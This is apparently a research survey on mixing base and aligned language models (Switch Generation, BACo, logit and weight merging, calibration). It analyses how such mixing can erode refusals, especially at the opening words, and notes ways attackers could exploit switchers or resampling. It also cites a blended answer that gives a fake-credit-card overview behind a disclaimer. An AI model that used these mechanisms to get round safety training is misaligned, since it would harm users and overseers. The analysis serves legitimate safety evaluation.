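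Greedy soup scored well, with 66.0 on CocoNot and 54.9 on Alpaca. This is weak evidence that merging in a base model is safe, because the method discards any model that doesn't help. The base model scored 11.9 on CocoNot by itself, so the soup may not have contained it. DARE-TIES, which has no such selection step, scored 24.0 on TruthfulQA and 52.8 on AbstainQA, well below greedy soup on both.

Switch Generation did best on CocoNot, and Feng and colleagues report that its advantage over the other methods was statistically significant (p < 0.01). It could be expected to do well on this test in particular because the aligned model always writes the first patch of 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 words, which is enough for a complete refusal. Once the answer contains a phrase like "I can't help with that", the text pattern matches no matter what the base model adds afterwards.

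This does not explain why switching beat the aligned model by at least 13 points. The aligned model wrote the opening in both cases, so the extra matches must mostly have come from later text. Some may be real improvements, since the instruction-tuned model declines more often than the aligned one and a switcher trained on CocoNot could have learned to switch to it. Others may be artifacts, since the training rewarded any output that matched the pattern. Reading the answers, or having a judge score them for harm, would help distinguish the two.

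The logit methods also had the lowest average over all 18 tasks, at 19.0, compared with 26.3 for text exchange, 29.9 for weight merging and 31.2 for routing. Feng and colleagues report that switching scored 12.9% higher than the other methods on average, in relative terms. On Alpaca, however, no combination matched the aligned model. Judging by these figures, leaving out the base model would work better when the main goal is following instructions.

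### Why averaging can lose a refusal

Suppose that a request has only two possible responses, refusing and complying. The aligned model refuses with a probability of 0.95 and the base model with a probability of 0.10. The arithmetic average with equal weights is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525

The model that was meant to be safe now complies almost half of the time.

Averaging logits has a different effect. A logit is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of a probability, so averaging logits multiplies probabilities together. The result is a geometric average:

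P(v) = P_base(v)^w × P_aligned(v)^(1−w) / Z

Here *v* is a token, *w* is the base model's weight, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, the raw value for refusing is √(0.95 × 0.10), or about 0.308, and the raw value for complying is √(0.05 × 0.90), or about 0.212. Dividing 0.308 by the sum of the two values gives a refusal probability of about 0.59.

Geometric averaging looks slightly safer in this example, but it gives more influence to whichever model is more certain. If the aligned model's refusal probability were 0.999 and the base model's stayed at 0.1, the geometric average would be 0.91 and the arithmetic average only 0.55. Geometric averaging also never produces a token to which the aligned model gives zero probability. However, it can make refusal much less likely when the base model is very certain not to refuse. If the base model's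 refusal probability were 0.001 and the aligned model's were 0.95, the geometric average would be 0.12 and the arithmetic average 0.48.

Merging logits takes a geometric average of the models' probabilities, which could explain how one base model outweighed two tuned ones. With equal weights and two tuned models that each refuse 95% of the time, the merged probability of refusal is 77% if the base model refuses 10% of the time, but 42% if it refuses only 0.1% of the time.

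Real answers have more than two possible openings, which makes the problem worse. Two tuned models may both refuse but start with different words. Geometric averaging favors tokens to which all the models assign high probability, so it can penalize both openings and promote one such as "The", which could begin almost any answer. A refusal can also go off course after the first word. If the first word keeps the answer on course with a probability of 0.59 and the next important word does so with a probability of 0.8, only about 47% of answers stay on course through both. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with supplied openings, "I apologize" alone was much less protective than a longer phrase, which points to the same danger.

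Switching avoids this problem at the start of an answer, because the base model has no influence on the next word while the aligned model is generating. A refusal therefore keeps its full probability of 0.95 there, and the risk shifts to later patches.

### Whether safety fades or collapses as the base model's share grows

A developer who wants more variety could start with the aligned model and slowly increase the base model's weight. It matters whether refusals fade gradually, which would give some warning, or disappear at a particular point. In the two-response example, the refusal probability changes smoothly:

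| Base model's weight | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Depending on how the program picks tokens, refusals can stop abruptly instead of declining gradually. With greedy decoding, the system would refuse every time until the probability of refusal fell below 0.5, and would then never refuse. That happens at a base weight of about 53% with arithmetic averaging and 57% with geometric averaging. Other requests would have different cutoffs, so the refusal rate over a large set of prompts could fall gradually even though the answer to each prompt flipped all at once. Sampling removes the sharp cutoff, but someone who asks the same question ten times is then more likely to get at least one compliant answer well before the halfway point.

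Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, gave geometric mixing a theoretical basis. They started from the multiplier exp(r/β) that preference training applies to each answer's probability. Dividing the drift penalty *β* by some number λ raises that multiplier to the power λ. A developer can recover the multiplier by dividing the aligned model's probability for an answer by the starting model's. It follows that

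P_λ(y | x) ∝ P_start(y | x) × [ P_aligned(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ]^λ

At λ = 0 this is the starting model, and at λ = 1 it is the aligned one. Values in between give what the aligned model would have been with weaker preference training, without any retraining. Calculating the formula for whole answers would mean adding up every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply it one token at a time:

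logits = λ × logits_aligned + (1 − λ) × logits_start

This is an approximation, because a token-by-token rule ignores what follows each token, and a token that looks harmless can lead mostly to bad answers. The method also roughly doubles the time and memory needed to produce an answer. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this overhead by training a single model to imitate the blended predictions, which fixes the mixture in its weights.

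Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with Zephyr-7B models and a question about making a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the answer gives instructions, and at λ = 1 it warns that this is a crime. At λ = 1/6 the answer begins by saying that it does not condone criminal activity, then gives a general overview of how to make the card anyway. A text pattern like the one used for CocoNot could count that as a refusal. One prompt can't show how often this happens, and Liu and colleagues normally start from an instruction-tuned model, not a base model, although they note that a base model would also work. Still, the example suggests that a partial blend can keep the polite opening of a refusal while providing information that a refusal would withhold.

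Values of λ above 1 extrapolate beyond the aligned model. At λ = 10, the credit card answer is still a warning, but the text starts to become incoherent. Proxy tuning has the same form as λ = 2 when the aligned model is the best of the group and the base model the worst. In the two-response example, λ = 2 would raise the refusal probability above 0.999, but proxy tuning had the lowest CocoNot score, 7.3, below the base model's. Its score of 2.8 on the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA suggests that its output was also incoherent. If so, the low CocoNot score doesn't mean that base-model behavior returned. Checking whether the answers were readable would confirm or rule out this explanation.

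Merging weights can behave differently from averaging predictions, because a model's output does not change in proportion to its weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved step by step from Llama-2-7B to its chat version:

θ(α) = θ_base + α × (θ_chat − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and α runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the chat model). At each step, the merged model answered 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, and its answers were searched for refusal phrases. Attacks succeeded much less often at the chat end. With the chat model's prompt format, a merge that contained a little of the base model was about as safe as the chat model itself.

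Random changes to the weights had a more abrupt effect. Peng and colleagues pushed four aligned models in random directions and found that safety held steady within a certain distance, which they call a safety basin, then dropped almost all at once. The models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing, so broken text alone does not explain the drop. General ability declined gradually, so a developer who watched only a quality score while changing the weights could miss the point at which the refusals disappeared.

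Two later papers build on this idea. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region where the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold under limited random changes. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a basin for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average safety score on AdvBench stayed at 0.9 or higher when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to its weights.

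These results do not establish a safe merging ratio. Moving from an aligned model back toward its base undoes the safety training, so a given distance in that direction could do more harm than the same distance in another. Peng and colleagues tested this path on one pair of models, using plain requests. Their scoring also made the base model look safer than it was, because the model sometimes repeated the safety instructions from the chat format and the search for refusal phrases counted these as refusals. They also used deterministic decoding, which tends to make changes look sharper than they would with sampling.

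Disguised requests, by contrast, often failed after small random changes to the model's weights. Peng and colleagues found this using adversarial prompts written to defeat a particular aligned model. Such changes give some protection against an attacker who reuses old prompts, but they point out that attackers could design prompts to work on the original model and several altered versions at once.

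### Whether a switcher protects refusals outside its training

The switcher in Switch Generation learns from task scores, and Feng and colleagues included CocoNot among its training tasks. Its high CocoNot score therefore shows that a system can learn when to decline if it is rewarded for doing so. The score doesn't show how the system would perform on other safety tests, or how a switcher trained only on poetry or math would behave.

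Feng and colleagues tested the general version on six datasets it had not seen, covering cultural norms, personal interests, competition math, knowledge puzzles, science questions and medical exams. It beat greedy soup and text debate by an average of 3.9%, but none of these datasets measures safety. They also tried the switcher with other groups of models. One group contained only the base and aligned versions of Tulu 3, which makes it the closest match to mixed decoding as most people would use it. With that pair, the switcher beat each model alone on TruthfulQA, a set of hard reasoning tasks and trivia questions. Feng and colleagues did not repeat the CocoNot test in any of these settings.

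It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the trained switcher. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with random choices, the GSM8K score fell from 59.6 to 44.7 and the TruthfulQA score from 39.2 to 27.1. They ran this comparison on five datasets, but CocoNot was not one of them. If random switching had declined almost as many CocoNot requests as the trained switcher, the protection would be due to the fixed rule that the aligned model goes first, and that rule would carry over to any task.

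The rule about the first patch probably protects against plain harmful requests. Chawla and colleagues got most of the benefit on such requests from only a few tokens of help, and the rule provides 50. Disguised requests are harder. If the aligned model doesn't recognize the danger, its first patch will be a helpful introduction, and the switcher then chooses which model supplies the details. When GPT-4o labeled what each model contributed, the base model's most frequent role was recalling knowledge. That makes sense for trivia, but the dangerous part of a harmful answer is usually recalled knowledge too.

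Random selection adds to the risk because the program does not always use the switcher's first choice. It keeps the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least 70%, then draws one of them. Suppose the switcher gives the aligned model 60%, the base model 25% and the instruction-tuned model 15%. The program drops the instruction-tuned model, and the base model's share of the draw rises to 29%. With these probabilities, the base model would write at least one patch in about 94% of answers with eight middle patches. A developer could lower this risk by always using the switcher's first choice, though that would probably reduce variety.

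The switcher may also be poor at choosing sequences of models that work. Feng and colleagues found that it used helpful sequences more often than unhelpful ones, but helpfulness accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how often it used a sequence (R² = 0.017). Across three tasks, switching solved 10.7% of problems that none of the models could solve alone, and failed on 8.2% that at least one of them could. That is a small net gain for trivia. If the same happened with refusals, the system would answer some requests that the aligned model would have declined by itself, and gains elsewhere would not make up for that.

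In their ethics statement, Feng and colleagues write that including base models might override the aligned model's guardrails, and that this could matter for adversarial use. Switching also gives attackers an opening that a single model doesn't, because the switcher uses the user's request to pick a model. Wording that resembles the tasks on which the base model did well in training could make the switcher choose that model more often.

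## Word-by-word routing for diversity: quality measured, safety not measured

Switch Generation uses a base model to raise task scores, while BACo, the word-by-word switching method of Wang and colleagues, uses one to make answers more varied. Wang and colleagues measured the variety and quality of BACo's answers in detail, and the results are mostly good, especially on short open-ended prompts. They did not test whether BACo still refuses harmful requests. That test seems particularly important because the base model's share of the words is largest near the start of an answer, and the start of an aligned model's answer usually determines whether it refuses.

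### How the router picks a model

BACo's best router, called -P-PUNC, combines a punctuation rule with a probability rule:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, such as a line break, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the router checks how much probability the base model gives to its own most likely next token. Below a threshold γ, the base model writes the next word. At or above γ, the aligned model does.

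If someone asks for a vacation idea and the answer so far is "You could go to", many places would fit, so the base model's most likely next word might have a probability of only 8%. That is below a threshold γ of 0.3, so the base model writes the next word. If it writes "New" and then gives "York" a probability of 90%, the aligned model writes the word after "New". With γ at 0, the aligned model writes everything, and with γ near 1, the base model writes almost everything except punctuation.

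A base model can be uncertain because it has several good options, because it hasn't learned a fact, or because refusing and complying are both plausible. The router can't distinguish these cases, and its rule treats them all as the first.

Nudging, which inspired BACo, uses the same signal in the opposite way, bringing in the aligned model when the base model is unsure. We can therefore infer very little about BACo from the good safety scores that Fei and colleagues reported for Nudging.

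Anyone running a safety test should also check the released code, because Wang and colleagues describe -P-PUNC in two ways. The steps above follow their main text. Their appendix has the base model write whenever its next token is not punctuation *or* its top probability is below γ. Taken literally, this rule would have the base model write nearly every word, whatever the threshold. The main text is more likely to be right, since it fits their claim that γ controls the mix.

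### Three restraints on the base model

Wang and colleagues added three rules to keep the output readable.

The aligned model always writes the first token, and switches happen only at word boundaries, so the aligned model writes the whole first word.

The last rule is that BACo accepts the special token that ends an answer only if it is also the aligned model's top choice at that point. Otherwise, BACo draws a different token. The aligned model can therefore prevent an answer from ending, but it can't always end one, because the base model can keep writing when the router has selected it. The base model could in principle continue after a refusal such as "I can't help with that" and provide the help.

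None of these rules checks whether the base model's text is harmful. An alternative router called -JUDGE came closest. It used another aligned model to check at each step whether the answer had room to vary and whether the base model's proposed continuation was reasonable and meaningful. It was slow and did worse than the simpler routers on most measures.

### How much variety the method adds

The main experiments paired Llama-3-8B with its aligned version on prompts from WildChat, NoveltyBench and Narrative-Discourse. NoveltyBench has short requests with many valid answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa, and Narrative-Discourse has requests to complete a story based on a film synopsis. For each prompt, the researchers drew ten answers and scored them on 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. The quality measures were a reward model's score and perplexity, which is higher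 when the text is less probable under the aligned model.

Wang and colleagues summarize the results with a number called coverage. They plot diversity against quality as the threshold changes, then rescale both axes. Zero on the quality axis is the base model's score at a temperature of 1, and one is the aligned model's. Zero on the diversity axis is the aligned model's score, and one is the highest possible score. Coverage is the area under the curve:

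coverage = ∫ diversity(q) dq, for quality *q* from 0 to 1

A perfect method would score 1. For the single models, the researchers traced the curve by changing the temperature.

| Test | Base | Aligned | Nudging | BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.142 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.474 |
| WildChat | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| Narrative-Discourse | 0.152 | 0.194 | 0.199 | 0.271 |
| Average of the three | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.261 | 0.403 |
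| NoveltyBench, with OLMo 2 7B models | 0.098 | 0.209 | 0.281 | 0.236 |

BACo's average of 0.403 is well above the 0.261 of Nudging, the strongest baseline, but most of that lead comes from NoveltyBench. On WildChat, whose prompts are closest to everyday use, the lead is only 0.055. With the OLMo 2 models, Nudging had higher coverage, although BACo supplied far more of the best individual combinations of diversity and quality. On the stories, BACo's coverage was also slightly below Nudging's (0.174 versus 0.194) when the researchers counted only differences in meaning.

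On NoveltyBench, a router that chose between the models at random reached a coverage of 0.451, close to the best router's 0.474. Wang and colleagues point out that random switching mostly varied the wording and did worse on measures of meaning. Even so, much of the overall gain seems to come simply from including a base model.

When the researchers replaced the base model with a second aligned model, coverage fell to 0.014. This suggests that developers can't easily get the same variety from two aligned models, though the researchers tried only one such pair and others might do better.

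### Why matched quality hides the cost

Wang and colleagues also tested BACo on tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, BACo's answers were more diverse than the aligned model's at the same accuracy. On the math problems in GSM8K, BACo's solutions were more varied and its accuracy remained high. For example, they report a Pass@10 score of 90%, meaning at least one of ten attempts was correct on 90% of the problems.

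Pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts is right, so it favors a method that produces varied answers. If all problems were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that got only 21% of its attempts right would score 90% on pass@10. Someone who asks once and trusts the answer needs to know the accuracy of a single attempt.

The IFEval comparison doesn't show how many more instructions would be ignored if a user switched from an ordinary aligned model to BACo at, say, γ = 0.3. To make the aligned model more diverse, the researchers raised its temperature, which also makes it follow instructions less well. They then compared the two systems at points where their accuracy was equal. This fairly tests whether BACo is better than a high temperature, and BACo does seem to be better. Measuring the effect of switching would require the accuracy of both systems at fixed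 settings.

The human ratings have the same design. Four computer science students rated answers to 20 prompts each from NoveltyBench and WildChat, with three answers per system for each prompt. On a scale of 1 to 5, BACo averaged 4.04 on NoveltyBench and 3.83 on WildChat, while the aligned model averaged 2.83 and 3.44. The raters also found BACo's answers more diverse in 79.0% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 63.9% on WildChat.

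The human ratings don't show that people prefer BACo to a normal chatbot. The researchers had tuned both systems so that a reward model scored them about equally, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. In one published example, the aligned model ran at a temperature of 1.45. The prompt asked for an email from a 74-year-old woman in Corfu to her boyfriend in Munich, and two of the aligned model's three emails turned into gibberish partway through. BACo's emails stayed readable and got ratings between 4.3 and 4.8. The raters evidently noticed damage that the reward model had underrated, which counts in BACo's favor, but the high temperature caused that damage.

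BACo scored 5.85 in the human study. In the researchers' first WildChat test, the aligned model scored 7.62 and the base model scored 1.28. If the scores from the two studies are comparable, BACo lost roughly 28% of the aligned model's lead over the base model. The studies used different prompts, so the true figure could be quite different.

### Answers that stop too soon

As the threshold rises and the base model writes more, BACo becomes more likely to end an answer early. In one case, a request for a joke produced only "Here's one for ya." The router had switched models after "ya.", and the next model apparently could not continue the answer.

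Wang and colleagues show the effect of the threshold with the prompt "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog." They used a simpler router without the punctuation rule, and always took the most likely token to make the changes easier to see. The sentence counts below leave out the line that introduces the story.

| Threshold γ | Length in tokens | Sentences in the story |
|---|---|---|
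| 0 (aligned model only) | 146 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 3 |
| 1.0 (base model only) | 46 | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.1, a girl named Sarah sits on a porch with the dog she rescued, and the story ends with a hug under the stars. At 0.3, the story still has five sentences but much less detail. At 0.6, Mary sees a boy playing with a ball, and nothing else happens. At 0.9, the story stops as soon as Mary and her dog reach the park. The higher thresholds make the story duller and also break the prompt's one explicit instruction. This is a single prompt, but Wang and colleagues report the same trend with other routers and sampling settings.

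The rule about endings can't fully prevent answers from stopping suddenly. It keeps the base model from ending an answer on its own, but the aligned model may end one itself when it has to continue from unfamiliar text. The human ratings probably understate the problem, because raters were told not to mark down long answers for stopping suddenly if the text before that was fluent.

Early stopping can help by cutting off text that would otherwise repeat endlessly. When it ends an answer too soon, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting the very short answer and sampling again. That would probably work well for stories and jokes, but it could be dangerous on harmful requests, because refusals are often short. If a system refused 90% of the time and the program discarded every refusal as too short, it would have about a 41% chance of getting a compliant answer within five attempts. A developer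 who adopted this fix would need to exempt refusals.

### No test of refusals or toxicity

The conference paper reports no results on toxicity, refusals or harmful prompts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the work as a chapter. The section headings of that chapter and its appendix cover routers, diversity, stories and human ratings, but not safety. The thesis includes another check for repetitive answers, based on the Artificial Hivemind benchmark.

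The existing scores can't show whether the outputs were safe. The researchers chose prompts that invite many different answers rather than ones that call for a refusal. The human raters judged fluency, relevance and substance, so they had no separate way to record that an answer was offensive or dangerous.

Wang and colleagues criticize methods that retrain a model for diversity because retraining can compromise safety and helpfulness. In their ethics statement, they write that more diversity might amplify harmful output without safeguards. They recommend using BACo with standard content filters or moderation, and say they designed it for open-ended writing and brainstorming, not for safety-critical uses. This advice is reasonable, but they did not test BACo with a filter, so they have not shown that a filter would be enough. They also call BACo "complementary to safety alignment", which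 may be too optimistic, since the method replaces some of the safety-trained model's words with another model's.

BACo's router and its restraints let through some base-model text that an aligned model would be unlikely to write. When asked to name one reputed job, BACo gave many sensible answers, such as a nurse or an art conservator. But one answer followed "One reputed job is:" with "Click here for more information", and another turned into what looks like part of an online job form. These scraps of web text are harmless, and they don't show that toxic text would get through at a similar rate.

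### Why the opening is the likeliest weak point

On all three sets of prompts, the base model's share of the words was high at the start of an answer and then fell. The models also switched most often at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models become more confident as the text grows, which leaves fewer uncertain places for the base model to fill.

Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the same early words, so BACo may weaken refusals more than one would expect from the base model's overall share of the text. This is an inference from two separate findings, and nobody appears to have tested it on BACo.

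The guaranteed first word probably offers little protection. Many refusals begin with "I", but so does "I'd be happy to help". Given only a request and the word "I", a base model could continue in many ways, so the probability of its most likely next word may well fall below the threshold. The router would then let the base model write the second word, even if the aligned model was almost certain to write "cannot".

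A hypothetical example shows how much the position of the base model's words matters. Suppose a refusal depends on the three words after the first, and each word preserves the refusal 99% of the time if the aligned model writes it and 70% of the time if the base model does. If the base model has a 20% chance of writing each of those words, the refusal survives about 81% of the time. If that chance is 60%, survival drops to about 54%. The base model's share of the whole answer could be the same in both cases.

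The real effect could be smaller, since base models sometimes refuse on their own and tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The aligned model also takes over often, so it may correct an answer that starts badly. Wang and colleagues measured the early peak on harmless prompts. On a harmful request, the base model might be more confident about its opening, and the aligned model would then write more of the early words.

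BACo may be safer than Nudging in one respect, since it switches to the aligned model when the base model is generating a dangerous procedure with high confidence. But this may not help much, because the two models' predictions are very similar once a harmful answer has begun.

A useful test would run BACo at several fixed thresholds on plain harmful requests, disguised ones and harmless ones, with ten answers to each prompt and a judge that looks for harmful content instead of refusal phrases. It could also compare the standard router with one that keeps the base model out of roughly the first 20 words. Wang and colleagues suggest thresholds that change with position to spread variety more evenly through lists. A low threshold at the start might also protect refusals, but it would probably reduce variety somewhat, because the base model now contributes most in the opening.

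## Whether base-model text brings back factual errors

BACo's router has the base model generate text when that model's next-word prediction is uncertain, even if the uncertainty comes from missing factual knowledge. A base model's probabilities tend to match how often its answers are right, and alignment usually weakens that match. But a reader sees only one answer, without its probability, and a base model's sampled answers can be wrong much more often than its most probable ones.

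### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is how often a model's answers are right. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Abstention means not giving a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Training can improve one of these and damage another.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.6 and wrong answers a total of 0.4. A program that samples from the model will be wrong 40% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely answer will be right. Judging calibration takes many questions. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions and about 60 of those answers are right, it is well calibrated.

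Sampling costs accuracy even then. If each question has two possible answers, a sampled answer is right with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

whereas the top answer is right 60% of the time. Now suppose alignment raises the top answer's probability to 0.95 on every question without changing which answer is on top. The model is now badly overconfident, because its top answer is still right only 60% of the time. Yet its sampled answers are right 59% of the time, up from 52%. Alignment can therefore make a model less calibrated and its sampled answers more accurate at the same time. Neither version ever abstains.

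### Why base models guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a well-calibrated base model must generate some false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear there only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind would be absent from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about that much probability to birthday statements that were not in its training text. Since there are 365 possible dates, nearly all of the statements it generates this way will be false.

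Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". In simplified form, their result is

error rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − δ − small terms

where δ measures miscalibration, and the small terms shrink as the training data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real web text repeats myths and mistakes, and a base model learns to reproduce those too.

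Not every language model has to invent facts. A program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which pretraining optimizes for. The 20% figure is also not a forecast for any particular model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship and found that its size varied a lot with the model and the data.

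### What alignment does to calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models end up calibrated. Pretraining penalizes a model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. On two-answer questions where the top answer is right 60% of the time, the average penalty at a confidence of *c* is

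−0.6 × ln(c) − 0.4 × ln(1 − c)

The expected cross-entropy loss is 0.696 when *c* is 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, when *c* is 0.6, so training on this loss pushes an overconfident model back toward 0.6. Training that only rewards right answers pushes *c* toward 1 instead, because the expected reward, 0.6*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*), rises with *c*. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this push but doesn't reverse it.

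Parts of the theory are still conjecture, but the experiments mostly fit it. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and math. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many aligned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version with preference training.

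The base models did worse on math when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak lead over the others. Someone who reads a single answer would therefore see many more errors than someone who draws 50 answers and takes the most common one.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) had already shown a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, in plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, give more recent figures for six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight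 to bands with more predictions. The result is the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, aligned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
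| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every aligned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. On average, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and calibration error more than tripled. Most of the increase in calibration error came from alignment training, and the chat format added a little more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to incentives, since developers optimize what they measure and generally don't measure calibration.

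A second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may matter more for mixed decoding. They showed aligned models a question with an answer already filled in, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn than when the same answer came from the user, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. In mixed decoding, the base model's words appear in the assistant's turn. If the base model writes a false date, the aligned model may treat the date as its own and build on it instead of correcting it. This is an inference, because the experiment used multiple-choice answers, not mixed text.

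Alignment probably changes how a model uses its knowledge more than what it knows. To find where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* copied the model's internal activity on a true statement into its processing of a false one and checked whether its true-or-false output changed. The maps for the base and aligned versions were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. A base model is therefore unlikely to add many facts that an aligned version of the same size lacks.

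A developer can also use a base model's calibration without including any of its text in the output. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a method that uses a base model's confidence to adjust the aligned version's confidence. This seems safer than letting the base model answer.

### Whether alignment reduces invention

The best-known evidence that alignment makes models fabricate less comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). On tasks whose answers should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time, while the aligned InstructGPT models did so 21% of the time. The difference is large, but the models are old, and the tasks test whether a model keeps to a source rather than whether it can recall facts correctly.

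Results on facts recalled from memory are less favorable to alignment. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B in several ways to write biographies. The base model wrote some of the training biographies alone and others with access to retrieved documents, which made those more accurate. They tested each trained version on 183 people or other entities, using an automatic checker to compare each claim with reference text.

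| Version of Llama-2-7B | Claims that were correct | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Instruction-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Instruction-tuned on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference-trained to favor its more accurate biographies | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
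| Preference-trained to favor retrieval-based biographies over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last row is the most surprising because the model produced about 59% more false claims than the base model, even though it was trained to prefer biographies that were much more accurate than the rejected ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that the training text contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to write unfamiliar details whether or not it had any basis for them. They also found that ordinary preference training favors long, detailed answers, which leave more room for errors.

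More than half of the base model's claims in the table were false, so it isn't a good source. But the table also shows that replacing aligned text with base text won't always add errors, because the result depends on how developers trained the aligned model. In a later experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-70B on its own knowledge for factual requests and on human answers for the rest. This raised the share of correct claims by 5.6 points compared with standard alignment, without making the model less helpful.

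Other comparisons also vary by task. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) includes a set of tests in which base models beat their tuned versions in most categories. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In all six families, the aligned model did as well as the base model or better overall, although good calibration might have been expected to favor the base models. Every model did poorly.

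### Saying "I don't know"

Ordinary scoring discourages models from abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model always does at least as well by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten widely used benchmarks gives any credit for "I don't know", and that credit is partial. They propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

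Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured how each stage of training affects abstention. Their benchmark contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with successive versions of Tulu 3, the family Feng and colleagues used in their mixing experiments. Instruction tuning and preference training generally made the model abstain more often when it should. The main exception was questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about dosage. Abstention on those fell sharply during instruction tuning. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced abstention again.

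Adding a base model would therefore probably reduce abstention on most kinds of unanswerable questions, but it might increase abstention when details are missing. Results also depend on the benchmark, since the Tulu 3 base model beat the aligned one on AbstainQA in Feng and colleagues' comparison. Kirichenko and colleagues used a judge model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in their results may be unreliable.

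Reinforcement learning can also encourage abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, and the model got better at handling them. In a pilot study, one example of an unanswerable question in the prompt triggered this behavior. A developer could try adding such an example to the base model's prompt in a mixed system, though too many might make the model decline questions it could answer.

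The base model can also easily undo an abstention partway through. If the aligned model writes "The exact date is unknown, but it was probably", the base model may invent a precise date, and the sentence will still sound cautious.

### Emulated fine-tuning: a larger base model's knowledge

A base model can add knowledge when it is much larger than the aligned model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined three models to test this: a large base model, a small base model and the small model's aligned version. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, calculates each next token as follows:

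P(token) ∝ P_large base × ( P_small aligned / P_small base )

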